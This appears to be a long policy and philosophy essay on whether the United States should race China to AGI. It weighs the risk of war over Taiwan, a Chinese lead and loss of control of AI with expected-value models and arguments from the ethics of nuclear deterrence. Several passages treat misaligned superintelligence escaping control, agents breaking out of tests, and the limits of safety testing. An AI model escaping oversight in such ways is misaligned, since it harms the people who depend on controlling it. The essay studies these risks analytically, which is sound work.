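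The harm of losing control may be less than 100, because a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). If the average harm were 50, racing could add almost 4 percentage points to the chance of losing control before restraint became better. But anyone who considers permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party as bad as extinction would need a reason to consider permanent rule by machines much better.

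Safety tests may not be precise enough to settle the matter. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time, and one with a 20% chance fails 20% of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they are poor at distinguishing these two, since ten passes in a row would favour the safer system by only about three to one. If a rushed system might have either a 2% risk or the 1% risk of a careful one, it would take more than 200 consecutive passes to favour 1% by ten to one. Real tests can reveal more than a pass or a fail, but a difference of one percentage point would still be very hard to measure.

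As with war, researchers could ask the same forecasters for the chance of losing control of AI under a race, a one-year slowdown and a verified agreement. AI companies could also publish how often their agents break out of tests and how long each system spent in testing. If rushed systems caused far more incidents, this would support a higher estimate of the added risk of losing control.

Knowing whether inspectors can find hidden computing power would help estimate the first input, the reduction in the chance of a Chinese lead. A trial in which American and Chinese inspectors checked a few data centres would give some idea. If they could reliably account for the chips, a Chinese lead would be less likely even without racing, so racing would reduce the chance by less.

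The harm of a Chinese lead is the hardest of the three to study, but whether a lead would become a decisive advantage is partly a technical question. If military experts put the chance of that at 5% rather than 50%, the racer's estimate of the harm would fall from 15 units to 1.5. Racing would then prevent 0.6 units of harm, less than the one unit that the racer expects from loss of control. Even the racer would then favour restraint, unless AI too weak to defeat nuclear deterrence were also less likely to escape control.

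More precise forecasts of a Chinese invasion would change the verdict much less. On these figures, research on whether a war would end in famine matters more than better forecasts, because the war term is large only if the average harm is very high. The interactions between war and unsafe AGI discussed earlier would add perhaps half a percentage point to the chance of losing control. In the first example, this reduces racing's margin from 0.985 to 0.485, far more than the entire direct war term does.

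### What Charles Jones's models include

Economists have published expected-value models of a related choice, how much extinction risk to accept for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that can use AI to make consumption grow by 10% a year, at a constant annual risk of extinction. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. At a 1% risk, another year of AI brings a 10% gain and an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, so society should continue. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, so society should stop at once.

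The verdict therefore changes when the risk doubles from one point to two, as in the example above. The matching numbers are a coincidence, because the two calculations have different inputs.

If using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long society should keep using it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

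In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. These are the highest risks worth accepting for 10% growth:

| γ | Death rate stays the same | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The figures in the right-hand column are much higher because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of benefit, while extra consumption gets less valuable as people get richer. These figures would be too high for racing, because Jones compares having AI with never having it, and a country that holds back may get most of the same benefits a few years later.

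Jones's model has no term for war or a rival country. It assumes a single planner decides for everyone, and *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that extends the model, calls the assumption of a collective decision "a big if". War could be added fairly easily, because Jones treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. If racing raised the chance of war by 5 percentage points, and the average harm from a war were equivalent to 20% of people dying, this would use up one percentage point of the 4.9% acceptable risk in the table, or about a fifth. If the average harm were equivalent to 0.3% of people dying, it would use up only 0.015 percentage points.

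A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), assumes that AI will arrive and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. After allowing for the chance that much of the spending would not work, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. His baseline estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year. He has since said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB 2026).

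A country could race and spend more on safety at the same time. In the example where racing adds 2 points to the risk of losing control, racing would be the better choice if this spending removed at least a tenth of the added risk. The spending might not achieve this during a race, because safety researchers may need time more than funding.

Jones says the 2025 model could include other existential risks through its discount factor, which lowers the value of the future. A higher chance of dying in a war would then make preventing an AI catastrophe slightly less worthwhile. But the model would treat war as a background danger, so it would not show that one policy made war more likely than another.

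### What Nick Bostrom's model includes

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%.

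This first model compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the acceptable risk is much lower. In his basic timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ before launch and m₁ afterwards, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. His formula implies that society should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. Society should then wait about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

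These waits seem too short because Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, too high, at 2.5%. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die in old age, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With m₀ at 0.8%, the same formula would have society wait until the risk is about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would take roughly ten years instead of eight months, or slightly under ten because the death rate rises as people age.

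Bostrom's more detailed models allow for diminishing returns from a longer life and for faster safety progress once AGI exists. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

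In his paper, he treats war mainly as a reason not to wait long. He suggests that AI just short of AGI could raise geopolitical tensions enough to cause a major war, and he finds that the best pause would be shorter if the death rate doubled while society waited to deploy AGI. But a doubling from 2.5% to 5% would mean about 200 million extra deaths every year. A 12.5% chance of a US–China war over ten years, with an average harm of 0.3, adds only about 0.004% a year, which would hardly change the result.

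The model leaves out who builds AGI and the possibility that hurrying towards it could itself cause the war. Bostrom says that the benefits of living in the leading country are outside his paper's scope. He does mention ways a pause could lead to conflict, such as countries accusing each other of cheating on an agreement. He also suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period under inspection.

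*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) has a simpler version of the same trade-off. According to Bostrom, it weighs the dangers that build up while society waits against the one-time risk of deploying superintelligence. Binder found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more. A war over Taiwan could count among the dangers of waiting if it would happen regardless of AI policy, but it would have to count against going faster if racing caused it.

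Models of AI races have the opposite gap. The one by Armstrong and colleagues includes the first and third terms of the inequality but leaves out the term for war. That term would usually be small on the estimates here, but a model without it misses the cases in which it determines the verdict.

As Bostrom's work shows, the inequality also leaves out the deaths that an earlier AGI could prevent. If racing brought a successful AGI one year sooner, and that AGI could prevent almost all deaths, it would save about 62 million people, avoiding 0.8 units of harm. That is nearly as large as racing's margin in the first example. Even 2% of that benefit would favor racing in the case where restraint won by 0.015. But new treatments would take time to test and distribute, and the benefit would be lost if AI killed everyone. The benefit also would not depend on the United States reaching AGI first,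 so it supports reaching AGI sooner more than it supports beating China.

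## Whether war deaths may be traded against uncertain long-run outcomes

The worked example used one scale of harm for a war over Taiwan, a Chinese lead in AGI and the loss of control over AI. Some people would reject that scale, because deaths in a war a few years away seem too different from a tyranny or an extinction that may never happen. Philosophers had a similar argument during the Cold War, when American nuclear weapons lowered the risk of Soviet domination but could also lead to nuclear war.

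### Lackey, Kavka and the choice between disasters

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), the philosopher Douglas Lackey judged nuclear deterrence by how many people it was likely to save or kill. He later summarized the argument in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985). A nuclear war would probably be two-sided if the United States kept its nuclear weapons, while if it gave them up, the Soviet Union might still attack but would face no nuclear retaliation. Lackey claimed that the two-sided war would kill at least 15 times as many people, so deterrence saves lives only if it makes nuclear war more than 15 times less likely. If a disarmed United States had a 3% chance of being attacked, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below 0.2%, and Lackey did not believe it was that low.

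His ratio covers only deaths, and he discussed nuclear blackmail separately. Counting only deaths would leave out most of the case for racing, since a Chinese lead might be a disaster even if few people died.

Gregory Kavka criticized Lackey's argument in 1983. He had already proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle for people who can rank probabilities and harms but cannot put reliable numbers on them. Under this principle, they should choose the option least likely to lead to any of the disasters. Kavka thought that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination, but less likely under deterrence than domination would be under disarmament, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible. According to Knowt's *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'*, a set of unsigned study notes, Lackey tried the same principle and thought it favoured disarmament.

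McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, points out that Kavka's ranking is not enough to settle the matter, because either disaster could happen under either policy. Some invented numbers show the problem:

| | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

As Kavka assumed, war under deterrence (10%) is less likely than domination under disarmament (12%), but disarmament still has the lower overall chance of disaster. McMahan prefers to reduce the chance of the much worse disaster unless doing so raises the chance of the lesser one by significantly more.

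We can apply Kavka's rule to racing using the earlier middle estimates, in which racing adds 1.3 percentage points to the chance of a US–China war and two points to the chance of losing control of AI. The table adds these two figures, which assumes that the disasters do not overlap.

| Alternative to racing | What counts as the political disaster | Racing removes | Racing adds | Kavka's rule favours |
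|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short slowdown or agreement | Any Chinese lead | 5 points | 3.3 points | Racing |
| Short slowdown or agreement | Lasting tyranny, Chinese or American | 0.0025 points | 3.3 points | Restraint |
| Long American halt | Any Chinese lead | 40 points | 3.3 points | Racing |
| Long American halt | Lasting tyranny, Chinese or American | 6 points | 3.3 points | Racing |

The last row changes if a long halt would give researchers time to solve alignment. Racing might then add ten percentage points to the chance of losing control, and restraint would be better by about five points.

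The rule was supposed to avoid the need for numbers, but applying it here shifts the dispute to what counts as a disaster. If a seven-month Chinese lead and human extinction both count, the rule gives them the same weight. Equal weighting might be tolerable for disasters of roughly equal severity, but it makes the rule a poor guide to this choice.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is the source of the earlier warning about "Better dead than Red" reasoning in an AI race. In the passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the paper describes several powers gambling this way at once as "global Russian roulette". If two powers each took an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is 19%. Wang's advertisement told Trump that America must win the AI war, so at least one prominent advocate of racing co-wrote this warning.

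### Counting future generations

Lackey describes a dictator who holds 100 prisoners. The dictator can draw one name and execute that person, or take a 1% chance of executing everyone. Each prisoner has a 1% chance of dying either way, so Lackey thinks a prisoner has little reason to prefer either option. But if the 100 prisoners were the whole human race, executing everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, which McMahan considers a terrible loss in itself.

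In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, because far more people could live then than now. Their most restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, is about 10¹⁴ future people, or ten billion a century for a million years.

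The comparison between war and extinction depends heavily on whether future people count. If only people alive today count, a nuclear war that kills 500 million is about 6% as bad as extinction. If future people count equally and the population recovers within a century or two, the total loss from the war is perhaps a billion lives, including people who are never born, and the war is only 0.001% as bad as extinction.

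A nuclear war could still matter greatly to a longtermist if humanity might never recover from it. A one-in-1,000 chance that humanity never recovered would mean an expected loss of 10¹¹ lives, a hundred times the billion in the example. Most of the expected harm of a war over Taiwan would then come from the small chance that it led to a nuclear war from which humanity never recovered.

The harm from lock-in, like the harm from extinction, grows in proportion to the number of future people. If a permanent tyranny made every future life half as good, it would be half as bad as extinction, whether there were 10¹⁴ future people or 10²⁴. Longtermism therefore doesn't favour racing or restraint by itself. Its main effect is to make conventional war and temporary domination negligible next to lasting tyranny, which is a reason to race, and loss of control of AI, which is a reason for restraint.

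On the alarmed estimates for Chinese leadership, racing lowers the chance of a lasting tyranny by six percentage points. If it adds two points to the chance of losing control, and losing control is as bad as extinction, racing is better when a lasting tyranny is more than a third as bad as extinction. On the cautious estimates, a lasting tyranny would have to be 800 times as bad as extinction for racing to be better. Longtermists can therefore disagree about racing as much as anyone else. Bostrom emphasizes the lives that an earlier AGI might save, but longtermists would give these little weight because a year's delay is tiny compared with a million years.

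McMahan mentions an opposing view that nothing can be worse for people who never exist, so extinction harms only those who are alive when it happens. On this view, a lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction because its victims would actually exist. That would strengthen the case for racing. But a tyranny would also affect which people were born, and it is hard to say that it makes someone worse off if they would not otherwise have existed.

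### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad argues that longtermists overestimate the value of preventing extinction because they forget that humanity might die out later anyway. In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), he uses a model in which the risk of extinction, r, is the same every century and each century of human life has value v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v, however high r is. A higher r means more risk to remove, but also a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

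Suppose that the risk is 20% a century and restraint cuts it to 18% for this century only. That is a tenth of the risk, so with ten billion lives a century:

- value if the risk stays at 20% in later centuries: 0.1 × 10 billion = 1 billion lives
- value if humanity, having survived this century, certainly lasts a million years: 0.02 × 10¹⁴ = 2 trillion lives

The second figure is 2,000 times the first. In Thorstad's model, a nuclear war that kills a billion people is again about 2% as bad as extinction, instead of 0.001%.

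Longtermists often reply that this is an unusually dangerous period, and that risk will fall once people learn to manage new technology or settle other planets. AGI itself might reduce other risks. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that risk will fall a lot and stay low. Extinction by AI would still be a very serious harm on his argument, but nobody could justify an astronomical estimate of that harm just by assuming a long and safe future.

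He has also argued that effects on the far future should decide fewer choices than longtermists think, partly because the effects of most actions are hard to predict and tend to fade. Which country reaches AGI first might be an exception, if lock-in is possible. If it isn't, the difference between an American and a Chinese lead might matter for a few decades and then become hard to trace.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

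A small chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives can outweigh any plausible death toll from a war over Taiwan. The general view behind this claim, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that a tiny chance of a sufficiently better outcome is preferable to any good outcome, even a certain one.

Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than a certain smaller good. One argument starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99% chance of saving ten. Most people would take the 99% chance. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving 100, and so on. After 459 such steps, the chance of success is below 1%, though the number of lives is absurdly large. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Rejecting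 a step means thinking that a slight drop in probability can outweigh any increase in the number of lives saved, and the other option has strange consequences too.

Bradley Monton has argued that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. This avoids fanaticism, but a government could then ignore the risk of each of a thousand small steps in a race, even if together they made a disaster likely. Jeffrey Sanford Russell objects to another of Wilkinson's arguments, which concerns how a person's preferences should change as they learn more. He says the general principle behind it is inconsistent with fanaticism.

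Fanaticism is less of a concern here because an added risk of one or two percentage points is not tiny. Someone can take a 2% chance of extinction seriously without accepting every gamble in Wilkinson's argument. But the cautious estimate was that racing reduces the risk of lasting tyranny by only 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000. If a lasting tyranny would be as bad as losing 10¹⁴ lives, even that small reduction is worth 2.5 billion expected lives, about 20,000 times the 122,000 expected deaths in the earlier example of a higher risk of war.

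We learn little about China from a result like this, because almost any policy that could conceivably affect the distant future can produce one. If racing added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, the same method would give an expected loss of 100 billion lives. A government that always gave in to tiny chances of vast harm would also be easy to blackmail. Beijing could demand Taiwan and threaten a nuclear war that it almost certainly did not intend to start.

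### Uncertain deaths and uncertain futures

Both the war deaths and the long-run benefits of racing are uncertain. There may be no war, racing may not make one more likely, and a war could kill anywhere from dozens of people to billions. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The paper adds that people often do not know whether a proposed remedy, such as smaller arsenals, would raise or lower the risk. It is also unclear whether racing would raise or lower the risk of war, with estimates ranging from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 5.

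The evidence about conventional war is better than the evidence about lock-in or loss of control. Armies have fought over islands before, engineers have tested the weapons, and wargames can at least explore how a battle might develop, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence or a government with one. That is a reason to trust estimates of conventional war more, though a nuclear war between great powers has no precedent either.

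Some people try to allow for weak evidence through ambiguity aversion, which *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes as deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can give precise ones. The paper distinguishes this from risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

Ambiguity aversion can favour either policy. Take the earlier scale, on which everyone's death counts as 100, and leave out war, which made little difference. Suppose that racing adds somewhere between 0.1 and five points to the chance of losing control, and that restraint adds between five and 40 points to the chance of a Chinese lead:

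| Harm of a Chinese lead | Extra harm from racing | Extra harm from restraint | Choice of an ambiguity-averse person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 to 5 | 0.5 to 4 | Restraint |
| 15 | 0.1 to 5 | 0.75 to 6 | Racing |

This person compares only the highest figure for each policy. Both choices are equally cautious, and which one this person makes depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. So uncertainty about the benefits of racing isn't enough to make it reckless, nor is uncertainty about China's intentions enough to make restraint reckless.

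An even more cautious rule, maximin, compares options only by their worst possible outcomes. Humanity might go extinct under either racing or restraint, so maximin favours neither. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) examines difficulties with such precautionary rules when probabilities are deeply uncertain or when values cannot be put on one scale.

### Whether anyone may add up the harms at all

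Some people think certain acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka looks for a principle that at least some of them could accept. He proposes that total good and harm should decide a choice only if an enormous amount of harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice unless someone takes the most useful option, and that option involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

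Racing might qualify under Kavka's principle. A lasting tyranny would be a grave injustice, and on the middle estimates racing adds well under one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war, in which American forces might kill huge numbers of civilians. But the principle only permits weighing the harms against each other. Someone who accepts it still has to work out whether racing or restraint would do less harm.

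Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to do what is best for the far future, but only on the assumption that doing so breaks no serious moral constraint. That assumption is reasonable for a donor choosing between charities, but less obviously true for a government whose policy might lead to a war on other people's territory.

### People who did not choose the risk

People in Taiwan would be among the first to die in a war, and the island's 23 million people have no vote on whether the United States races to AGI. By 1985, Lackey had moved beyond counting casualties to argue that nuclear deterrence imposed unfair risks on third parties. He cites George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk is fair when it is reciprocal. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and all benefit from being able to drive. Countries without nuclear weapons could not return the risk that the nuclear powers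 imposed on them, and Lackey calculated that the nuclear powers had only 33% of the world's population.

The imbalance is greater with AI, because the United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, but everyone would suffer if either lost control of a superintelligence. A famine after a nuclear war would also kill people in countries that had nothing to do with Taiwan or AI.

Advocates of racing can reply that restraint also imposes risks on people without their consent. If restraint let China build a decisive advantage, Taiwan would probably lose its self-government, and its people would not have chosen that either. Taiwan's elected government also buys American weapons and wants American support. This suggests some willingness to risk war for the island's freedom, though it is not consent to a race for AGI.

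If the lack of consent ruled out racing, it would rule out restraint too. Washington could therefore still race, but the lack of consent gives it a reason to consult Taipei before adopting a policy that might make war more likely, and to give particular weight to risks that fall mostly on people who would gain little.

It also matters whether racing is meant to prevent harm or provide benefits. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because of people's autonomy, not their welfare. Preventing Chinese domination would count as avoiding harm, so his argument does not rule out racing, but it does make faster economic growth a poor reason to endanger people in Taiwan. Medical progress is harder to classify, since a cure could count as a benefit or as the prevention of harm.

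### Who would be responsible for the war

If China invaded Taiwan without provocation, it would bear most of the blame for the deaths. Some advocates of racing might conclude that the United States need not count those deaths against its own policy, since otherwise any aggressor could control American policy by threatening war.

A government that expects its policy to get people killed has a reason to consider another policy, even if someone else would be to blame for the killing. Washington might also bear some of the blame. If China attacked chip factories because it reasonably expected an American superintelligence to disarm it, the attack might still be wrong, but Washington would share some responsibility for the situation.

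Beijing would also be responsible for a Chinese tyranny, so anyone who discounts the harms of a war because Beijing would be responsible for them should discount the harms of Chinese AGI leadership too. The harm of losing control of American AI would keep its full weight, because Americans would have built the system. In the first worked example, racing prevented 2.0 units of harm. If the harms Beijing was responsible for counted half as much, racing would prevent 1.0 unit and cause about 1.0075, so restraint would be very slightly better.

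The wars the United States has chosen not to start don't offset the risk it creates. Lackey rejects a similar defence of deterrence, that America deserves credit for never launching a preventive war against the Soviet Union. He compares this to giving a driver credit for staying sober.

### Whether freedom can be counted in lives

A person might refuse to say how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of political freedom. People risk their lives for freedom, and many admire them for it, so it seems wrong to treat survival as the only thing that matters.

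McMahan replies that one person's willingness to die for freedom does not justify risking everyone else's life. He thinks most people in the West would have found life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did. Each person could at least have made that judgment for themselves, whereas a nuclear war would take the decision away. He also cites the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged from a nuclear war to be authoritarian, so a large enough war would destroy much of the freedom it was meant to protect.

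These replies are weaker when the tyranny is run with AGI. People in the Soviet bloc could hope that the system would change, and a few years after McMahan wrote, it did. A permanent tyranny would remove that hope, and one with enough control over people's minds might leave them unable to judge their own lives. But a conventional war over Taiwan would not destroy freedom in the way Howard feared, so his argument applies mainly to nuclear war.

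Refusing to put an exact number on the harm also does not settle the choice. In the first worked example, racing was better if the harm from a Chinese lead was above about 5. Someone who is sure only that the harm is between 1 and 20 cannot say whether racing is better, but someone who is sure that it is above 10 can support racing without a more precise estimate. If freedom and lives cannot be compared at all, we have no basis for saying whether racing is worth the deaths.

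### What the ethics of preventive war adds

Like preventive war, racing risks deaths soon to avoid a danger that might never arrive, though racing is not itself an act of war. In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban argues against a general right to attack a country merely because it may become dangerous. His reason is that such a right would give rivals more reasons to fight and fear each other, leading to too many wars. He makes a limited exception for attacks on rogue states that are building weapons of mass destruction.

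Nagel mentions a similar argument for pacifism in *War and Massacre* (1972) but does not assess it. The argument is that a policy of never using force might do less harm over time than judging each case separately, even if following it would sometimes be wrong.

Luban's reasoning applies better to a Chinese attack on American data centres, or an American attempt to use AGI to disarm China, than to racing, because countries normally have a right to develop technology even when it alarms a rival. But his test of what would happen if everyone followed the same rule is still useful. If Washington may risk war to avoid living under a Chinese lead, Beijing may presumably do the same to avoid living under an American one. An advocate of racing can answer that a democracy's lead would be less dangerous, but Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept that, and how they respond affects how many people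 die.

Making war conditional on the other side's refusal may not remove the problem. After the Second World War, Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of armaments. Perkins considers this less wrong than proposing war outright, and thinks it counts in Russell's favour that he expected Moscow to comply. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996), denies that the distinction between conditional and unconditional preventive war is tenable. Perkins seems right that a threat likely to succeed is better than one likely to end in war. But this helps only if whoever makes the threat has judged the other side correctly, and Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal from a position of overwhelming strength depends on a similar judgement.

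Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to allow preventive force. In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), they argue that it can be justified to stop massive violations of human rights, but only if the countries proposing it answer to others. Those countries would have to present their evidence beforehand, let an impartial body examine it afterwards, and face penalties if they had acted wrongly.

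A similar arrangement for racing would require Washington to show outsiders its evidence that China was close to a dangerous lead. An American official came to regard the 2017 claim that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" as a sales pitch, which shows why such checks would be useful. Much of the evidence would be secret, and no international body could realistically punish the United States for getting it wrong. But Congress and allies such as Japan, whose forces suffered heavy losses in the CSIS wargame, could examine the evidence in private.
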